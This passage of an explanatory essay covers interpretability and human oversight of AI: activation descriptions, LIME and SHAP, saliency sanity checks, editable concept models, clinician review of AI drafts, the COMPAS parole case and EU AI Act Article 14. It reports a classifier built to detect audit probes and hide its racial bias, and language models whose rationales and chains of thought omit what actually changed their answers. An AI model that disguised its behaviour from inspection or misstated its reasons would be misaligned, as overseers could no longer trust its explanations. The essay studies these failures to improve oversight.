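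Bazzani and Mossing tested how well descriptions serve that purpose by having another language model read a description of the activations at the last black square and judge whether the hint had caused the wrong answer. They improved the autoencoder by giving it activations from more layers and from earlier in the text, which raised most of their other scores but not the score on this test. Training beyond the first 100 of 500 rounds did not help either. They suspect that the activations contain little information about what the model would have answered without the hint. If so, no description of them could replace removing the hint and asking again.

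Longer training made some descriptions less useful, even as the reconstructions continued to improve. For example, the descriptions became worse at revealing which method the model had used for an internal calculation. Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding true claims about the text and penalising false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing it throughout training made them vague and hedged, which is another way to avoid a penalty on text.

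Anthropic bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate a model's activations into text. But in the December 2026 update, Lindsey's team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Editing requires more reliable descriptions than monitoring does, because an editor who acts on a false description changes the model's answer, while a monitor's operator may only lose time on a needless investigation.

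## Explanations produced after the decision, compared with editable summaries

A description of a model's activations is one kind of post hoc explanation. More familiar kinds highlight parts of an image, score the features of a case or give reasons in prose. A person who disagrees with any of these explanations can correct it, but the correction doesn't change the decision because the model did not compute the decision from the explanation.

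### How the main methods work

A saliency map marks the pixels of an image that matter to a prediction. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how fast the model's score S for a class changes when one pixel of the image x changes slightly:

map = ∂S / ∂x

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes several refinements of the basic gradient map. One multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. SmoothGrad averages the maps from several noisy copies of the image. GradCAM takes the gradient at a late layer of the network, which gives a coarser map of whole regions.

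LIME and SHAP don't need access to the inside of the model, only the ability to run it. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, explain both methods. LIME makes altered copies of a case, for example by adding random noise to its features, and runs the model f on each copy x′. It then fits a simple linear model g by minimising

sum of [f(x′) − g(x′)]² × closeness of x′ to the case, plus a penalty for using many features

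The weights in g are the explanation. They describe how f behaves near this one case and may be quite wrong elsewhere.

SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. It starts from reference cases, replaces their values with the patient's one feature at a time, and records how much each replacement changes the prediction. A feature's credit is the average change it causes across every possible order of replacement. The credits add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction for the reference cases.

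In the invented knee model, for example, the score is −2 + 3 × spurs + 2 × narrowing. The encoder missed one patient's spurs, giving them a value of 0.1, and gave narrowing a value of 0.9. Suppose the only reference patient has neither spurs nor narrowing.

| Values the predictor receives | Probability of severe arthritis |
|---|---|
| Neither | 11.9% |
| Spurs at 0.1 only | 15.4% |
| Narrowing at 0.9 only | 45.0% |
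| Both | 52.5% |

Spurs add 3.5 percentage points if they come first and 7.5 if they come second, so their credit is the average, 5.5. Narrowing adds 33.1 points if it comes first and 37.1 if it comes second, so its credit is 35.1. The two credits add up to 40.6 points, the difference between 52.5% and 11.9%.

The gradient ranks the two features in the opposite order. At this patient's values, the probability rises by about 0.75 points for each 0.01 added to spurs, and by about 0.5 points for each 0.01 added to narrowing. The rankings differ because SHAP measures how much the current values contributed to the prediction, while the gradient measures how the prediction would respond to a small change. A radiologist who looked only at the SHAP credits might not check the spurs entry, which is wrong.

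A language model can also write a prose rationale when a user asks why it gave an answer. The model generates this rationale as new text after it has answered.

### Correcting the explanation

The radiologist can see spurs on the X-ray and thinks 5.5 points is far too little. If she crosses out the 5.5 and writes 55, the probability stays at 52.5%, because the predictor never used the SHAP credits. If she sets the spurs entry to 1 instead, the probability rises to 94%. A new SHAP calculation then gives spurs 55.2 points and narrowing 27.1.

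Like crossing out the 5.5, erasing a highlighted region from a saliency map or rewriting a rationale does not change the prediction. Pasting a corrected rationale into the conversation and asking again gives the language model a new input, but the model may not use it, as with an edited chain of thought.

A post hoc explanation can still help a person reject a bad answer, but only if it reflects what the model did and the reader recognises the problem. Researchers have found cases where each condition fails.

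### Maps of a scrambled network

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They took a trained image classifier, replaced its weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting from the output, and redrew the maps after each step. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explained how it recognised a bird should change.

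Plain gradient maps and GradCAM maps changed when layers of the network were randomized. Maps from Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomized, as did maps from Guided Backprop combined with GradCAM.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the image still showed the outline of the bird after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers. But the maps no longer matched the originals in which pixels counted for the prediction and which counted against it. A person looking at them could easily have missed the difference. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any trained model.

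In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the wrong answers. These networks could only guess on new images, yet Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. The researchers point out that if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, they could not be explaining the link between scan and diagnosis.

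Only some methods fail the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that scrambling changed the maps from every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified. But passing the test shows only that a map depends on the model, and a reader may still be unable to interpret it. Rudin gives the example of a dog photograph whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Such maps show which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them.

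### A classifier built to look fair

Slack and colleagues imagined a company that wants to use a biased classifier and expects a regulator to inspect it with LIME or SHAP. Both methods run the classifier on altered copies of real cases, and these copies often look unlike any real case. The researchers trained a detector to distinguish the copies from real cases. Their classifier decided by race alone when an input looked real, and used an irrelevant feature they had added to the data when it looked altered.

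They tested this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. LIME ranked the irrelevant feature first for every defendant in the test set. In one example, the weight for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the irrelevant feature received a weight of 0.42. The disguise was less effective against SHAP, moving race out of first place for 84% of defendants, or 67% when it used two irrelevant features. The classifier disguised against SHAP also gave the same answer as the openly biased one for only 91% of defendants.

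This attack needs a dishonest developer, so it doesn't show how often LIME and SHAP mislead people about ordinary models. But ordinary models share the weakness it exploits, because the explanation depends on how the model responds to inputs unlike those it was trained on, which may differ from how it responds to real cases. Madsen and colleagues reduce this problem in Steerling by training it on text with some words masked, so that text with a word removed resembles its training data. That makes the explanation more reliable, but a person still can't edit it to change the answer. Leakage can similarly keep an editable summary from reflecting how the model reaches its answer.

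### Clinicians and a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from being misled by a faulty model. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each of three conditions was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

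The clinicians saw two cases without a model and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw explanations in the form of heatmaps of the chest X-ray, Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, for the University of Michigan. One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, and its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density.

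| Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps reduced the harm by about 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This reduction was not statistically significant, but the interval does not rule out some protection. Even a 7.2-point reduction would have left the clinicians about 4 points worse off than with no model.

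Smaller studies also provide little evidence that heatmaps improve decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The improvement from adding the map was not significant. In another study in the review, 97 clinicians rated GradCAM maps as easy to understand and trustworthy, but the study only surveyed opinions.

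Named concepts may be easier to use than heatmaps. In the email study by Bogani and colleagues, people who saw the model's concepts followed its mistakes less often than people who saw only its answer. The comparison with heatmaps is loose, because most people can judge an email without training.

No group in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues could edit anything, and an editable summary would not necessarily have helped. Suppose the summary listed the patient's age, and the predictor had learned that old age means pneumonia. The entry "84 years old" would be true, so a clinician would have nothing to correct in the summary, even though the predictor's rule was wrong.

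### What language models write about their own answers

A prose rationale is easier to read than a heatmap, but Madsen and colleagues point out that standard training does not tie the text to the computation that produced the answer. Experiments have shown that chains of thought can omit hints that changed the model's answer. A rationale written after the answer is tied even less closely to that computation, because the model only has to write something that fits an answer it has already given.

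*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that models' written reasoning is not always faithful, even in ordinary use. Yang's own objection is that a person who checks the text after the model has produced it can reject the output but cannot trace an error to the step that caused it and correct it there.

Explicitly telling a model to ignore a factor may not stop that factor from influencing its answer. *IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving language models such an instruction, switching the factor between its two values, and measuring how much the answer's probability still changed. Across three sizes of the open model Qwen3 and three ways of asking, the instruction removed only 6% to 43% of the factor's influence. The study did not collect rationales, but one stating that the model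 had ignored the factor would have been false. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may follow such instructions better.

### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

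Rudin considers it a myth that readable models are less accurate when the data come as meaningful features, such as a person's age. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Because the team could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about the data, and fixing these improved the predictions far more than the choice of method did.

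Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains on images, but argues that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck models support this for knee X-rays but not for birds, where they lost 2 to 7 points of accuracy. For language models, Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The comparison comes from Steerling's developers, and the difference in computing power makes it hard to say how much of the gap is due to the readable concepts.

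Yang thinks large language models cannot be made fully readable. They represent far more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the concepts overlap. If every direction in the network had a single meaning, the network could hold far fewer concepts. Yang responds to this limit by proposing models with several readable checkpoints inside an otherwise opaque computation, rather than by defending post hoc explanations.

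Post hoc methods still have advantages despite Rudin's argument. They work on existing models, including ones whose owners will not replace them. Rudin concedes that companies can profit from keeping a model secret and sees policy as the only remedy. Until such a policy exists, an outsider who can only run the model can still apply LIME or SHAP.

Explanations produced after the decision can also expose faults that are hard to see in one case. A clinician with one patient may see nothing wrong with a heatmap that highlights bone, but a developer who compared the heatmaps of several hundred patients over 80 would be more likely to notice the pattern. Rudin agrees that saliency maps can show which parts of an image a classifier leaves out.

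An explanation can also help developers fix the cause of a fault. Anthropic's researchers, for example, used descriptions of activations to find the faulty training examples that made Claude reply in the wrong language. Removing the cause prevents the fault in later cases, which correcting one case's summary cannot do.

### Changing the rule instead of the entry

When the knee model's predictor gave spurs a weight of 0.3 instead of 3, no change to the entries could produce the right answer. Correcting the weight produced the right answer for that patient and for later patients with spurs.

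Changing a weight also affects later patients, so a repair in the wrong place is more dangerous. Suppose the weight is already 3 and the encoder has missed the spurs, leaving the entry at 0.1. A radiologist could still get a prediction of 94% by raising the weight to 30. But the prediction for a later patient with no narrowing and a doubtful 0.3 for spurs would then rise from 25% to 99.9%. An expert therefore has to check that the entries are right before changing a rule.

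In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) showed how to add an editable rule to a trained network. For each concept, they take 50 pairs of images and find the direction in the network's activations that best separates the images with the concept from those without it. A new image's position along that direction becomes its value for the concept. They then train a simple linear predictor on these values.

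"Post-hoc" here means the bottleneck is added after the network is trained. The new model computes its predictions from the concepts, so it replaces the original model rather than explaining it. The table shows the resulting loss in performance. The skin-lesion figures are AUC, the chance that the model scores a malignant lesion above a benign one.

| | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts plus an extra channel |
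|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 8 concepts | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions from a second dataset, same concepts | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |
| Birds, 112 concepts | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Everyday objects and animals, 170 concepts | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |

The extra channel recovers most of the lost accuracy by using the original activations to adjust the prediction. But when an editor deletes a concept from the rule, the same information may remain in the channel.

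In a user study, 30 people edited such rules in nine scenarios, typically deleting three or four concepts in about half a minute. Accuracy improved without retraining the model or using images from the setting where it would be used. Editing rules is much quicker than correcting summaries one by one because the participants did not have to look at individual cases.

Deleting a concept does not always remove its influence. Enouen and Galhotra (2025) point out in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* that the remaining concepts may carry some of the same information. A model that relied heavily on the deleted concept may also have too little left to predict from. Their method, CBDebug, therefore retrains the model after an expert marks the unwanted concepts.

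CBDebug's main step is to reweight the training images. In an invented example, a training set has 100 waterbirds, 90 photographed over water and 10 over land, and 100 landbirds with these proportions reversed. An expert marks the background as irrelevant. Shuffling the species labels would put about 50 photographs in each of the four combinations of species and background. CBDebug estimates the ratio of this shuffled frequency to the actual one and uses it to weight each photograph in training. A waterbird over water gets 50/90, or about 0.56, and a waterbird over land gets 50/10, or 5. Under these weights, the background no longer predicts the species. The method also alters some of the images to weaken the link further. Compared with the original model, it improved accuracy on the worst-classified group by up to 26%.

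### IDEA: experts edit a language model's rule

He and colleagues built IDEA for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. A language model first proposes factors that matter, such as stable employment and a good credit history. It then rates how likely approval would be for up to 256 combinations of these factors, in words from "very unlikely" to "very likely". An algorithm works out what number each phrase stands for and fits a rule to the ratings:

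probability = logistic(α + sum of β_j × f_j + sum of γ_ij × f_i × f_j)

Each factor f_j is 1 if it favours approval and 0 if not. The weight β_j is the factor's own effect, and γ_ij is the extra effect of factors i and j together. For a new applicant, the language model reads the application and fills in the factors, and the rule computes the decision. When the application doesn't determine a factor, the model makes 50 guesses and IDEA averages the results.

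An expert can delete a factor by setting all its weights to 0. In the paper's example, deleting credit history raises one applicant's chance of approval from 21.6% to 52.3%. An expert can also add a factor or specify how much one should matter relative to another, for example twice as much.

Deleting the factor removes its own terms completely, which an instruction in words did not do, but some of its influence may remain. If an application doesn't mention employment, the language model guesses it from the rest of the text, and a poor credit history could affect that guess.

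An analysis of IDEA's mistakes shows how many came from the rule. He and colleagues examined 50 wrong decisions from each dataset:

| Source of the error | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Misread factor | 58.4% | 31.6% |
| Wrong rule | 27.2% | 42.8% |
| Handling of unknown factors | 14.4% | 25.6% |

The smaller model misread one case, marking "thorough evaluation" as true of an executive who had dismissed a proposal without looking at the data. Anyone reading the case could correct that entry, and someone who knew the missing facts could also fill in unknown factors. With the larger model, though, the most common problem was the rule, which correcting the entries does not fix.

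To test rule editing, the researchers took 100 cases that IDEA had got wrong, 20 from each of five datasets. Experts deleted factors they thought irrelevant or added missing ones. These edits corrected 38 of the 100 decisions. When the researchers gave the same feedback in words to a language model using chain of thought, it corrected 12.

The comparison favours editing the rule, but it has two weaknesses. Each decision had only two possible answers and started out wrong, so any edit that changed the answer counted as a correction, even if the reason for the edit was wrong. The test also included no cases that IDEA had decided correctly. An edit that fixes one loan decision also applies to other applicants, and He and colleagues do not report how many correct decisions the experts' edits would have made wrong.

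Adding a factor can improve predictions for cases other than the one that prompted the edit. Three credit analysts independently listed nine factors for loan decisions, and six of these were among the language model's seven. The other three were the applicant's existing relationship with the bank, regional economic conditions and the quality of any guarantor. Adding them improved IDEA's accuracy on loans by 2.3%. An analyst who could only correct the original seven entries would have had nowhere to record that an applicant had been a customer for 15 years.

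## Human review in practice and in law: AI-drafted messages, a parole score and the EU AI Act

When a doctor corrects an AI-drafted message to a patient, the correction always takes effect, because the patient receives whatever the doctor sends. The doctor can also add anything the draft leaves out. Reviewing such drafts therefore mainly tests whether people notice errors. A prisoner who finds a mistake in his own file, by contrast, lacks the power to correct it.

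### Eighteen messages, four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation with 20 primary-care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician received 18 patient portal messages with AI-drafted replies to edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained serious errors, as Medical Economics reports in *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed the urgency of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave only general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

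Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. On average, they missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Bogani and colleagues' participants, who were not bird experts, left a similar share of wrong sparrow entries unchanged.

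For each faulty draft, at least 13 physicians missed the error but at most nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four edited the draft but left the error in. An edited message is therefore weak evidence that someone has checked its medical content.

Ninety per cent of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. If so, a more accurate model's remaining errors could be harder to catch.

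Every physician worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many would have missed the child's condition when writing a reply from scratch. No real patient was at risk, which may have made some physicians less careful than they are at work.

### Editing in everyday clinical work

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025. In the real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used before sending them. The drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies. In one case from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (2024), a physician replaced a 103-word draft with a 59-word message.

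More recent evidence suggests that drafts still need this work. Researchers at Dartmouth built a tool that compares AI replies with physicians' real ones and analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors. Errors and unnecessary details add to the editing, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). The drafts also often left out follow-up questions, Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*. Such a comparison can show how much editing a draft needs, but not whether a busy physician will do it.

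Careful review can use up the time that AI drafting saves. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts save about 20 seconds per message, but that reviewing them may offset this. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found no clear time saving in a small pilot. Three physicians reviewed 24 AI-written reports on how well patients with chronic diseases were following their treatment. They changed about 8% of the content and rated the reports close to their own in quality, but they still checked everything because they were responsible for what the patient received.

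The 8% is hard to interpret because the reports contained no planted errors, so light editing could mean that the drafts were good or that the physicians missed problems. The physicians also rated the time saved on a questionnaire, and no timings were reported. Still, the result points to a conflict for clinics between saving time and checking fully. If complete checking takes as long as writing, a clinic that adopts AI drafts to save time is relying on its staff not to check everything.

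### Why omissions are hard to see

An omission, unlike a false statement, leaves the reader no text to check, as with the written summaries of students. To notice that the reply about the sick child lacked a warning, a physician had to work out from the message what might be wrong with the child and then see that the draft did not mention it, which is much of the work of writing the reply. The advice about stomach viruses may also stop the reader from looking for another explanation, because it plausibly explains the symptoms.

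Biro and colleagues' results do little to confirm this reasoning. Five of the 20 physicians flagged the missed diabetic emergency, and at most seven corrected any one of the other errors, including the misspelled medicine. A difference of two physicians could easily be due to chance.

The interface Zhang and colleagues designed shows why the two kinds of error need different remedies. It puts a chart beside each passage so that a physician can check the written statements against the data without having to remember the data. For missing information, the system has fixed sections and a prompt that tells the model to state any gaps in the data. A separate rule marks a case as urgent if the patient has skipped an essential task, such as a daily blood-pressure check. Such rules can catch only the omissions their designers anticipated.

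### Question 19

*Code of Silence* (2017), a Washington Monthly article by the lawyer Rebecca Wexler, describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, who knew which entry in his file was wrong but could not change it. In July 2016, the New York State parole board turned him down, citing his high score for prison misconduct from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates risk from a questionnaire. He had been in prison for 26 years, since his arrest at 16 for his part in an armed robbery in which a car dealership employee died. He had gone ten years without a disciplinary infraction, and he had a job and a place to live waiting for him.

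The questionnaire resembles a list of concepts, except that prisoners and staff each fill in part of it. The program then computes the scores from their answers. Question 19, which staff answer, is "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" The staff member who assessed Rodríguez mistakenly ticked "yes", and the program used that answer like any other.

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, kept the weights secret, so Rodríguez could not look up how much the answer mattered. He learned about its effect by comparing his results with those of other prisoners. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Another man's answer to that question was changed from "yes" to "no" in a reassessment, with every other answer the same, and his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. This was in effect an edit to a single concept. Rodríguez did not know how the formula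 combined the answers, so the same change might have lowered his own score by a different amount.

He complained in writing, and in September 2016 a rehabilitation coordinator agreed that the answer should change and that the board should not use the original assessment. Staff did not redo the assessment, even after he filed a formal grievance. In January 2017 he went before the board with the same score, and this time the board granted him parole. He left prison in mid-May, according to The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017). That article says he could not persuade anyone to correct the error, but the fuller account in Washington Monthly shows that staff acknowledged the error in writing and did not correct it.

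Rodríguez knew what an editor needs to know, but the authority to make the correction belonged to the staff. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, Wexler argues that companies should not be able to withhold trade secrets in criminal proceedings. Access to the weights would have spared Rodríguez his detective work, but it might not have been enough. He had convinced the coordinator by September, four months before his hearing, and still needed a way to make the prison act on the correction before the board met.

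Letting prisoners change their own answers would create another problem, because they have an interest in the score. The answer to Question 19 is also a matter of opinion. Dan Hirschman, a sociologist writing for The Society Pages, points out that a score computed from subjective answers cannot be perfectly objective. A "yes" is hard to defend after ten years without an infraction, but two honest assessors could disagree about a mixed record. It might be better to let prisoners dispute an entry and have someone other than the original assessor decide by a fixed date.

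Nobody can say whether a corrected score would have freed Rodríguez in 2016. New York's parole board must also consider a person's record in prison, release plans and other factors, as the Vera Institute of Justice explains in *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*. In 2023 the institute examined 168 hearing transcripts and found that most people the board turned down had low COMPAS scores, according to San Quentin News' *Prisons block artificial intelligence use for parole suitability*.

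### Rewriting a complaint before deciding it

An organisation can also have a machine rewrite a person's words before deciding their case. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested this on US consumers' complaints about financial companies. Language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different ages, places, education levels and social standing, and were told to preserve every fact. Three AI systems then chose between no action, a correction without payment, and payment.

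Complaints whose wording suggested an older, college-educated or better-off writer received slightly more generous outcomes. On the main test set, the rate at which the systems awarded money differed by at most half a percentage point. Individual decisions varied more, with two versions of the same complaint leading to different payment decisions 2.6% to 6.3% of the time.

Priest then had GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, rewrite the complaints in one plain, polite, chronological style before the decision. The table shows the gaps between groups on a scale where 0 is no action, 1 is a correction and 2 is payment. A gap of 0.03 is the same as moving three complaints in 100 up one step. Jev, the second system in the table, gives a probability for each outcome instead of a single answer.

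| Gap between writing styles | Original styles | One standard style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini: college over high school | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4o-mini: high over low social standing | 0.024 | 0.003 |
| Jev: older over younger | 0.015 | −0.012 |
| Jev: college over high school | 0.008 | −0.007 |

The rewriting nearly removed GPT-4o-mini's two gaps but reversed Jev's, so that complaints in younger and less educated styles did slightly better. A repeat on 100 complaints was too small to confirm GPT-4o-mini's improvement. Both systems still responded to relevant facts about as strongly as before, but neither became clearly more consistent when the same complaint was worded differently.

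The rewriting also changed some of the facts. Two other language models compared a sample of the rewritten complaints with the originals. In 6.5% of the sample, at least one model found a change that could affect the outcome, but both models found one in only 0.2%, so the true rate is uncertain.

A rewrite can lose something important even when it keeps the facts. In an invented example, a widow writes that she has begged the bank three times to stop charging her late husband's account and that she can't sleep. The standard version reads, "The customer asked the bank three times to stop charges on her late husband's account." This keeps her grounds for a refund but leaves out her distress. Priest notes that the rewritten complaints were less emotional, and that distress can be a sign of vulnerability, which some regulators expect firms to recognise.

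Priest warns of a "loss of voice", in which an organisation describes a complaint in words the complainant did not choose. The paper recommends giving the standard version only to the automated system and keeping the original for the record and for human reviewers. The organisation could also show the complainant the standard version and invite corrections before the decision, though the study did not test this. This would give the person who knows what happened the power to correct the account, which Rodríguez lacked.

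### What Article 14 asks of a human overseer

The EU's AI Act, a law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, makes human oversight a requirement for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems used in employment, education and law enforcement. Article 14 requires developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current wording, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an overseer must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

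- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

These powers mainly concern the system's output. An overseer who can reject a risk score satisfies the fourth item, even if they cannot correct a false answer in the questionnaire and recompute the score. The power to intervene might include such a correction, but Article 14 does not specifically require it. The article also gives these powers to the overseer, not to the person affected by the decision, so someone in Rodríguez's position would still depend on an official to act.

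The requirement to interpret the output correctly refers to the available interpretation tools. These tools can also be inadequate. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, heatmaps did not clearly protect clinicians from a biased model.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. One difficulty they see is that it places the duty on the developer, who controls the interface and the instructions, while the organisation using the system controls the workload and much of the training. Article 26 requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the organisation should share the duty where it controls the causes of the bias.

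The second difficulty is proving why a reviewer missed an error. Biro and colleagues could measure missed errors because they knew which drafts were faulty and had 20 physicians review each one. A court usually has only one decision to examine, and a physician who missed one child's emergency might have been tired or mistaken about the medicine. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could look at how the organisation set up the review, including how long overseers spent on each decision.

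Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that developers will satisfy Article 14 with a notice telling overseers that automation bias exists. Such a notice might achieve little, since most of the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study trusted the drafts whose errors they missed. Laux and Ruschemeier prefer to read the word "effectively" in Article 14 as requiring measures that actually make over-reliance less likely. Such measures could go too far and lead overseers to reject sound outputs, which would also harm the people affected.

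None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. For systems used in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment also weakened a separate duty on staff knowledge. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they must support their staff in learning about it.

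### Can a review rule make things worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that such rules can do harm. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents, and concludes from research on how people use algorithms that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. The policies then create a false sense of security, because an agency can adopt a faulty system and point to the person who is supposed to catch its errors. When something goes wrong, that person can be blamed instead of the agency or the developer.

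Green was writing about governments, but the medical evidence fits much of this argument. A clinic could describe its AI drafts as physician-reviewed even if its physicians missed two thirds of the faulty ones. Zhang and colleagues note that physicians keep full legal responsibility when they use AI tools, so a physician who sent the reply about stomach viruses could be liable for the model's omission.

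Supporters of human review can reply that imperfect checking is better than none. If the system had sent its drafts automatically, all the faulty ones would have reached patients, whereas the physicians in the simulation corrected about a third of them. Bitterman, a researcher quoted in Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, calls human review "an essential safety step" but not a complete solution.

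How far this answers Green depends on whether a clinic would send AI replies without the promise of review. If it would, having a physician check them prevents some harm. If it would not, physicians would write their own replies, and the simulation did not measure how many errors they would make that way.

People can also consider circumstances that a score leaves out. At Rodríguez's second hearing, a commissioner pointed out how young he had been at the time of the crime and said he could still rebuild his life. Green accepts the value of such judgement, but he objects to treating human review as enough to make a doubtful system acceptable. He does not propose removing people from decisions or banning algorithms.

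Green would instead require an agency to justify in writing why the algorithm is suitable and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve both before the agency could use the system. Article 14 does not require public approval, but if courts adopt Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, developers would need to show more than that an override button exists. An organisation could gather evidence using Biro and colleagues' method, by giving its reviewers drafts with known errors, in a test where nothing reaches the public, and counting how many errors they correct.
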